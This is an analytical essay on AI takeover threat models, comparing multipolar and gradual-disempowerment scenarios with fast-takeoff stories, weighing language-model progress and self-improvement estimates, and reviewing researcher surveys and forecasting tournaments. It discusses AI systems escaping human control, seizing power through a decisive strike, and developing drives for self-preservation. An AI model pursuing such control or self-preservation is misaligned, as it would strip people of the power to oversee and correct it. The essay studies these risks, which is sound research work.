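Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, described a takeover caused by many automated companies rather than by any single machine. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, companies buy software that does the work of managers. The companies that automate most grow fastest and trade increasingly with one another. Their shareholders get richer, so few people object, and regulators can't keep up. This "production web" eventually uses up things that people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

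Critch emphasised that removing one company or one AI would make no difference, because a competitor would take its place. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one keeps people in charge and grows 5% a year while the other automates and grows 10%. After thirty years the first has only a fifth of their combined business, though nobody has attacked it.

The weak point in Critch's story is that shareholders also need oxygen. If the AI managers really served them, the companies would have reason to stop or to ask for laws that bound everyone. The story therefore works only if the machines don't do what their owners want or the owners can't agree on limits in time. Climate change makes the second possibility fairly believable, though people have more time to respond to it than they would in his story.

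Critch also described scenarios in which automated weapons or markets quickly run out of control, so his argument requires many actors but not a slow takeoff. In a 2024 essay he called the danger "industrial dehumanisation" and explained why he chose to work on AI for healthcare, an industry that depends on keeping people alive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions will lose much of their incentive to treat people well. For example, a general strike would pose little threat to a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies and policed its streets with machines.

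The losses could reinforce one another. Rich automated companies could buy political influence and use it to weaken the laws that protect human workers, leaving people with even less money and influence. None of this requires an AI that wants power. People's shares and votes could still protect them while courts and officials enforce those rights, but less so if the officials are machines too, or depend on people who no longer need anyone's consent. The argument is less specific than Christiano's about when the loss would become irreversible, so it is harder to test.

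### Where these positions fall

In the table, "yes" means more likely than not in that story. The table lists each story separately because Christiano told two and Kokotajlo changed his mind.

| Story | Fast takeoff | Single dominant actor | Decisive strike | What makes AI powerful enough to take control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 2019 argument | no | possible | possible | Secret discoveries |
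| *AI 2027*, darker ending | nearly | yes | yes | Computing power and automated research |
| Christiano's whimper | no | no | no | Competition over measurable goals |
| Christiano's bang | no | no | yes | Dependence on AI and correlated failure |
| Critch's production web | no | no | no | Competition between companies |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | no | no | no | Institutions that no longer need people |

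Kokotajlo's 2019 argument is hard to place because his probability of 30% or more falls short of "more likely than not". He defended the possibility of a slow rise to domination and left open whether the winner would use its power. By the time of his review, he had moved towards Christiano's "bang". That is a mixed position, though the "strike" may be only a wave of failures with no plan behind it.

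Half of the stories in the table are in the bottom row, with Hanson. They end in a loss of control without a fast takeoff, a dominant actor or a decisive strike. The common-cause explanation is about why those three claims occur together, and it predicts that people without the compact view will reject them, so these stories don't count against it. They do mean that people also fear takeover for other reasons, and that a person's overall probability of disaster is weak evidence of whether she thinks intelligence is compact.

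*AI 2027* is a more awkward case, since it comes close to all three claims by reasoning about computing power. If enough people reasoned this way, the link between the compact view and those claims would be weaker. Christiano's remark about a fast enough takeoff raises a different problem. He rejects a compact core but thinks, much as he did in 2014, that a faster takeoff favours a single powerful AI because it leaves less time for many systems to spread. If others reason as he does, people who agree about intelligence but disagree about speed would still disagree about whether one actor would dominate, and the compact view wouldn't fully screen off one claim from another.

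## What the record of language models says about the three properties

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, neither had a general-purpose AI to study. Companies have since trained hundreds of language models, and the results are evidence about whether intelligence is compact, powerful and quickly improvable. If the three claims about takeover come from a single view of intelligence, evidence for or against that view should count for or against all three.

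Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 standard tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores about 142, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### A short recipe and a growing bill

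If the method behind intelligence is compact, people should be able to describe it briefly and other teams should be able to repeat it. Language models fit both expectations fairly well. The standard formula for how a model's errors shrink as developers add data and computation has been public since 2022. Late starters also catch up with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro eight months after GPT-5, and it scores almost the same. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that training it took about a seventh of the computation used for GPT-5.

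Yudkowsky also expected that a small team with ordinary computers might get there first, but the record suggests otherwise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the computation behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff numbers at the leading laboratories have doubled or tripled each year. Capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

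Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A company that needed only the published recipe would have little reason to run so many experiments.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives an idea of what the extra work consists of. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an analysis of the contest by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Training became 33 times faster over 82 improvements, an average gain of about 4% each. METR estimated that a 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. If that very uncertain figure held for all 82 improvements, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or three years of one person's work.

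The contest gives some support to both sides of the old debate. Hanson expected progress to come through many small improvements, and it did. But three person-years is well within the 30 that Byrnes allows for getting from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one. The contestants were refining a known design, though, so their speed is a poor guide to how long it takes to invent a new one.

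### Broad but uneven ability

On the compact view, a model that gets better at programming should also get better at unrelated tasks.

Some recent gains have been large. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

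Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that a single underlying model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black-hole physics, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. These are a company's claims about its own product, and outsiders can't tell how much of the robotics gain came from practice on similar tasks. Even so, a set of separate tools would be unlikely to improve at both robotics and black-hole physics in the same release.

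Ordinary jobs have proved harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guide. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that then topped the capabilities index, did the work to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

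The models' strengths also differ from field to field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the usual rate, so the unevenness is real but modest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick called it "almost" a general intelligence, because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

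So language models are much more general than Hanson's picture of separate tools implied. But to take control of the world, an AI would have to carry out long, messy projects reliably, and language models still fall short at that.

### Rapid progress with rising effort

Quick improvement is harder to judge from a rising score, because the inputs to training have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying a model's training computation by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to its index score, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more hardware. If hardware grows 4.5-fold in a year and software becomes three times as efficient, the index should rise by about 17 points. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year, so growing inputs can account for the whole trend.

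Progress did speed up once. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to models that reason at length and to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A new training method probably caused this, since AI was doing little of the research at the time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers copying short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023 and handing whole files to AI agents in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the document also says that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers, a model from April 2026 did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

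The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose steeply, from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

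None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Researchers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and they can spend $600 a day on agents that achieve little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and names several observers, including Greenblatt, who think the agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun fit this view. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to work on the already highly optimised program, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions.

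### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of software efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson call this r, and it was the only number they needed because they imagined AI doing all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present, when people still do much of the work.

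The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 index points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which was released 15 months later and scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no benefit, productivity rose 9% per point. Tripling software efficiency would then make research only 1.9 times as productive, and the next round of gains would be smaller. The loop would eventually turn a threefold improvement into about a twelvefold one, which is a large gain but not a runaway one.

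The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a newer estimate that software efficiency across the whole development process is growing tenfold a year. The table shows the result for each combination of these inputs, with the growth of research effort held at threefold. The first row uses the paper's own values.

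| Growth in software efficiency per year | Productivity gain from AI | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 9% | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 4% | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 9% | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 4% | 0.6 |

Three of the four combinations fall short of 1, and the one that doesn't uses the most generous value for both inputs. It also assumes that research effort is still only tripling, though OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return to research is lower than calculated. The calculation therefore suggests that the loop wasn't self-sustaining in mid-2026, but the margin is not large, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

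Even a loop that passed the test might not run for long. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can optimise and half from one it can't. Eliminating the first half would only double overall efficiency, and progress would then slow down. New algorithms may also need more chips than anyone has. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's ability equals its training computation multiplied by the smaller of its software efficiency and its training computation. With 10 units of computation, raising efficiency from 10 to 1,000 would not increase the model's ability.

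AI could also speed up AI research without becoming much better at anything else, because algorithms and code are easy to test automatically and much other work isn't. Someone could therefore expect AI to improve itself rapidly in the laboratory and still doubt that the resulting systems could run a factory or win a war. The compact view rules out this combination because it treats skill at AI research as one use of a general ability.

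In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A more recent figure gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the highest index score at 174, 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September. At the usual rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months. But Epoch AI sometimes recalculates old scores, and a single jump doesn't establish a trend.

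### How long the leaders stay ahead

The lead has repeatedly passed from one company to another, whereas a single developer should be moving further ahead if one team had found the secret of intelligence and kept it. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken first place, and Epoch AI gives their median time at the top as about seven weeks. These figures somewhat overstate the turnover, because some models replaced one from the same company and some differences were within the margin of error. Globaia counts only changes from one company to another and finds 12 since March 2023, or about one every four months.

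The pace didn't slow in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a rival index. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

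Open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow proprietary ones fairly closely. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. An 8-point gain normally takes seven months, so the four-month estimate may be too low. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October. Even with this lag, open models can have dangerous skills. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Epoch AI also finds that open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, though training them takes far more hardware than running them.

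The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. If the number of AI workers grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a seven-month lead would mean about 6.5 times as many workers. That would matter a great deal in a contest between states, but several competing American companies share the lead.

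Public rankings can miss a lead that a company keeps private. OpenAI, for example, offers its most capable security model only to approved customers, and an internal research system might never appear in an index. The rankings also cover a period when the feedback loop was probably too weak to sustain itself. A four-month lag would matter more if growth began to accelerate.

### Two ways to read the record

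On one reading, the compact view combines several beliefs that can each be true without the others. A method can be short to describe and still cost billions of dollars to use well. A model can be competent in almost every field and still fail at most whole jobs. Progress can be fast because spending grows, with no sign that it would continue if spending stopped. Someone could then reasonably expect very powerful AI and still doubt both a foom and a single winner, and the evidence would give no reason to raise or lower confidence in all three claims together.

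Byrnes would answer that language models are the wrong kind of system to test his view, because they get most of their ability by imitating people. Their need for large amounts of data and many chips, and their gradual progress, would then be features of one inefficient method. He made this distinction before most of the results above came in, so he didn't invent it to explain them. But if he sets aside the slow progress of language models for this reason, he can't use their breadth as evidence for a simple core of intelligence, which leaves the brain as the main evidence.

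The arrival of a new kind of learning system that needs only a few chips and little human writing could distinguish the two readings. If it went within months from being unimpressive to beating the best language models in many unrelated fields, Byrnes would be right, and the record of language models would have been a poor guide. If each new method instead started weak and improved as budgets grew, the case for separate beliefs would be much stronger. A stall in language models wouldn't settle the matter, since Hanson could explain it as easily as Byrnes could. Nor would a few years without such a system, because Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years runs from 2030 to 2050.

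The question would no longer matter if the loop passed 1 with a fixed number of chips, because a foom could then come from language models themselves.

A few people have already changed one belief and kept others. In his concession about deep learning, Yudkowsky revised an opinion about intelligence itself, but he still expects a superhuman AI to defeat humanity. Kokotajlo's retreat from his 2019 argument is weaker evidence about the common cause, because that argument was about how fast rivals catch up rather than what intelligence is.

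## What surveys of AI researchers show about how the beliefs group

No published survey appears to have asked many people about a fast takeoff, a single dominant actor, a decisive strike and the nature of intelligence, and then compared each person's answers. That comparison is needed to show how these beliefs group across the field, because a few prominent people changing their minds can't show it. Several surveys cover some of these topics, and the one that comes closest to covering the first three went to specialists in AI safety and governance.

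### Sudden superintelligence and its rivals

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at organisations such as MIRI and AI Impacts, and 75 (56%) replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Each researcher had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was to have happened through each of five scenarios or some "other" one.

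In the survey's first scenario, labelled "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. This option combines speed, a dominant actor and a decisive advantage. The second and third scenarios were Christiano's "bang" and "whimper", and the others were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual researchers spread their probability much less evenly. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Their confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

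The sudden-superintelligence scenario doesn't seem to have a large separate camp of believers. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, so at most a quarter of the researchers gave the scenario a probability above 20%. Clarke and colleagues calculated that if the researchers had split evenly into six camps, each certain of one option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points, compared with the 13 found for this scenario. A small group of committed believers could still exist, since the mean was a few points above the median.

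These figures are conditional on an AI catastrophe happening, so they don't show how likely respondents thought one was. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain and someone who thinks it a one-in-a-million chance could both give the first scenario 15%. That scenario also combines the three claims, so a researcher who expected many AIs to leap ahead together could not record accepting one claim and rejecting another.

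A reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, and Clarke answered that the correlations were weak. These weak correlations are hard to interpret. When probabilities have to add up to 100%, raising one means lowering others, so with six equally variable options the average correlation between pairs is −0.2 even if no opinion links them. Clarke added that the survey had told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have weakened the correlations. A sample of 75 can also reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or stronger.

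About 69% of the researchers said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they came to think a fast takeoff was less likely. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that most of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. People who hear of new ways for things to go wrong have to take probability from the old ones.

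### Expectations of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts surveys a much broader group, researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports an earlier expert survey that also covered how quickly AI would develop and what risks it would bring. But AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016, so its results can be compared over time.

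For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Katja Grace and her colleagues reached 18,459 authors, offered each $50, and received 2,778 replies (15%). The survey defined high-level machine intelligence, which the table calls human-level AI, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent saw one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

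| Question | Number of answers | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years? | 299 | About an even chance |
| Will technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times, after human-level AI? | 298 | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| Will machines be vastly better than people at all professions after human-level AI? | 282 | 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

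Grace and her co-authors concluded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the median researcher did not expect a rapid intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. A foom would take months, which is faster than anything in the table, so anyone who gives 10% to vast superiority within two years has to give 10% or less to a foom. However, the two years begin only once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such a machine is already well past the level of a typical person, so some of the progress from human level to vast superiority would have happened before the two years began.

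The median answers to the first two questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those years, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047, almost entirely after 2022. So language models changed many researchers' opinion of when human-level AI would arrive but had little effect on their opinion of what would follow. This is only mild evidence that the two opinions have different sources, because different people answered each time and the answer "about an even chance" covers everything from 41% to 60%, which could hide a modest shift.

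AI Impacts ran the next edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had contacted by mistake. The even-chance date moved again, to 2042. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from 5% to 10%.

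That question covers the gradual loss of control Christiano describes as well as a sudden conquest, so the increase could have come from people who expect no takeoff. Researchers were also less worried about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, which substantially or extremely concerned 46% of them, than about false information, which concerned 83% to that degree. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

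Nobody appears to have published correlations between the explosion answers and the rest of the survey, and the survey's design makes some of them impossible to calculate. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that the survey can include more questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the same method in the 2016 edition. Random assignment gives a fair estimate for each question. But because no respondent answered more than one of the explosion questions, analysts can't tell whether people who expect faster technology also expect vastly superior machines.

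Nearly every respondent in 2023 also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, and AI Impacts has made the anonymised answers public. An analyst could test whether the 299 people who judged the explosion argument expected worse outcomes the more they believed it. A sample of that size can reliably detect a correlation as small as about 0.16. The test would cover beliefs about speed and harm, but not beliefs about dominance or the nature of intelligence.

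A weak correlation in this group would be poor evidence against a common cause. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. People's views of intelligence can shape their expectations about takeover only if they have worked out what those views imply, and most of these researchers probably haven't tried. The specialists in Clarke and colleagues' sample had tried, but there were only 75 of them.

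### Tools and agents

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for groups of beliefs directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 interviews. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

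Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

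To find the clusters, Field calculated the correlation between the answers to each pair of statements and drew a link wherever it was statistically significant and at least 0.25. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such link, on average, among the 36 possible pairs, so it is unlikely to explain the links. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, with one answer accounting for about 6% of the variation in the other. Because the method groups statements rather than people, it also doesn't show how many respondents fitted either cluster and how many held a mixture.

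A few respondents may also have had a large influence. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey, and their average scores are all consistent with a group of only seven. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. They disagreed even more strongly that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, averaging 1.29. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the gap between the safety researchers and everyone else would create a correlation of about 0.14 between the two statements, even if the opinions were unrelated within each group. That is more than half the correlation Field required for a link. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the pattern remains.

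In Field's survey, only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think of future AIs as tools without goals (29% against 41%), though knowing it may also be a sign of belonging to the AI safety community.

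We can learn little about the three claims from the clusters, because none of the nine statements is about speed, a dominant actor or a strike. The statements concern an AI's aims, which the compact view doesn't settle. Drexler, for example, expected AI services to behave as tools but still thought progress could become explosively fast. Christiano expects some systems to seek influence, which puts him nearer the "agent" cluster, but he thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely.

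Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence. This was the survey's closest statement to one about the nature of intelligence, and it is not among the linked ones. In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers on a similar question. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 52.4% thought general intelligence required a fundamental discovery and 19.4% thought current methods were enough. About 26% of the same researchers said that AI could already improve itself recursively, and 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

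A table of how the answers combined would be useful, but the question of whether general intelligence needs a discovery is a poor measure of the view that its method is compact. Byrnes and the reader who told him that deep learning already is the simple core both hold that view, but only Byrnes would say that a discovery is needed.

### A questionnaire that would test the explanation

A direct test would put every question to every respondent. It would ask them to assume that human-level AI will arrive, so that disagreement about dates didn't affect the answers, and it would collect probabilities instead of a yes or no. The wording might look like this:

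| Belief | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | How likely is AI to go from matching a typical professional to far surpassing the best people in nearly every field within six months? |
| Single dominant actor | How likely is one AI system, company or state to end up far ahead of all others? |
| Decisive strike | How likely is it that some person, AI or group will take control of the world in one sudden move that nobody can resist or reverse? |
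| Compactness | How many more discoveries as important as the Transformer do we need before an AI can learn as well as a person: none, one, a few, dozens or hundreds? |
| Power | If an AI surpassed the best programmers, how likely is it that it could also learn to run a factory within a week? |
| Quick improvement | Once AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips, will each doubling of software efficiency take more or less time than the last? |

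The compactness question avoids the problem with the Cybernews poll. Byrnes might answer "one" and his critic "none", but both answers are at the compact end of the scale. The last three questions don't mention takeover. Half the respondents should answer them before the other questions and half after, because people who have just described intelligence in one way may adjust their later answers to match.

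Analysts could then test for screening off with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two beliefs go together once the influence of a third is removed:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AV × r_BV) ÷ √((1 − r_AV²)(1 − r_BV²))

Here A might be belief in a fast takeoff, B belief in a single dominant actor, and V the compact view. Each r is the correlation between the two beliefs in its subscript. If V correlates at 0.6 with both A and B and is the only thing connecting them, A and B will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and their partial correlation controlling for V will be zero.

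Any error in measuring the compact view distorts this result. If the answers to a single question correlate at only 0.7 with people's actual views on intelligence, the two 0.6s fall to 0.42 and the partial correlation rises to 0.22, which would make a perfect common cause look incomplete. Averaging five equally good questions lowers the partial correlation to about 0.09, so the questionnaire needs several questions on intelligence for every one in the table. Question wording also affects the answers. In 2023, the even-chance date moved from 2047 to 2116 when AI Impacts asked when machines could do all occupations instead of all tasks.

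The survey would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a leftover correlation of 0.1. AI Impacts could reach that number by giving the whole set of questions to a third of its respondents, which would have been 926 people in 2023. The survey would also need a second sample of AI safety specialists, because few conference authors have thought much about takeover. Analysts would need to look at the two samples separately, because combining two communities can create correlations that exist in neither.

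Respondents should also estimate how likely a dominant actor is in a fast takeoff and in a slow one. If many people gave very different answers to the two questions, analysts would know that some of the correlation came from a direct link between speed and dominance, like the one in Christiano's 2014 argument.

A single survey can't show which belief came first. Researchers could give randomly chosen respondents a short text arguing that intelligence is compact and see whether their other beliefs change. Field tried something similar with four passages about AI, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article for comparison, and found that opinions barely changed. It would probably work better to question the same people again after a real surprise, such as the arrival of the new kind of learning system that Byrnes expects. If those who changed their minds about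 intelligence also changed their minds about all three claims, and everyone else kept their views on both, that would be strong evidence for the common-cause explanation.

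## What forecasting tournaments show about the two camps

The closest thing to such a before-and-after test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brings experts and skilled forecasters together to forecast long-term dangers. In 2022 and again in 2023, it collected probabilities from people who disagreed about AI, had them argue for weeks or months, and collected their probabilities again. Few people changed their probabilities much. But the institute also recorded what each side expected on dozens of specific questions, including some about sudden leaps in AI and about AI escaping human control.

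### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the four-stage Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were specialists in AI or other dangers to humanity. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with top records on short-term questions in earlier tournaments.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although everyone had incentives to share their best arguments. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), a report on the follow-up project, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of AI causing human extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%, so the expert figure for extinction was about eight times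 as high.

A person's view of intelligence should affect her forecasts about AI but not her forecasts about nuclear war. In the tournament, however, the specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. The gap was much wider for AI. Part of the disagreement therefore looks like a general difference in outlook, and a view of intelligence could explain only the additional gap on AI. The general difference may exist because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

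Group medians don't show whether the same people gave high figures for every risk. Suppose three experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, 5% and 0.1%, and from nuclear war at 5%, 0.1% and 5%. Both medians are 5%, but only one of the three is worried about both. To tell general pessimists from people worried about one risk, analysts would have to compare each person's answers across risks.

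### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

Critics of the tournament suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them while also covering a dozen other topics. So in April and May 2023 the researchers brought together 22 people to discuss only AI.

The researchers chose eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to put it above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. As a result, much of the concerned group came through one network.

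Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
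| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The odds implied by the concerned group's median forecast were about 330 times those implied by the sceptics' median at the start and about 210 times at the end. Little of this narrowing was due to argument. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

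By the end of the project, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The journal Risk Analysis published an account of the project, subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", in 2025 (listed in Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*).

These forecasts measure belief in existential catastrophe, not AI takeover. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast for this reason, after moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover.

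### The questions that would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events whose occurrence or absence would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. The researchers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each one, a forecaster estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the forecaster's probability of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

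They scored each question by how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer:

expected information = P(C) × D(u₁, u) + (1 − P(C)) × D(u₂, u)

Here C is the event, u is the forecaster's present probability of catastrophe, and u₁ and u₂ are her probabilities if C does and doesn't happen. D measures how far the new probability is from the old one:

D(v, u) = v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u))

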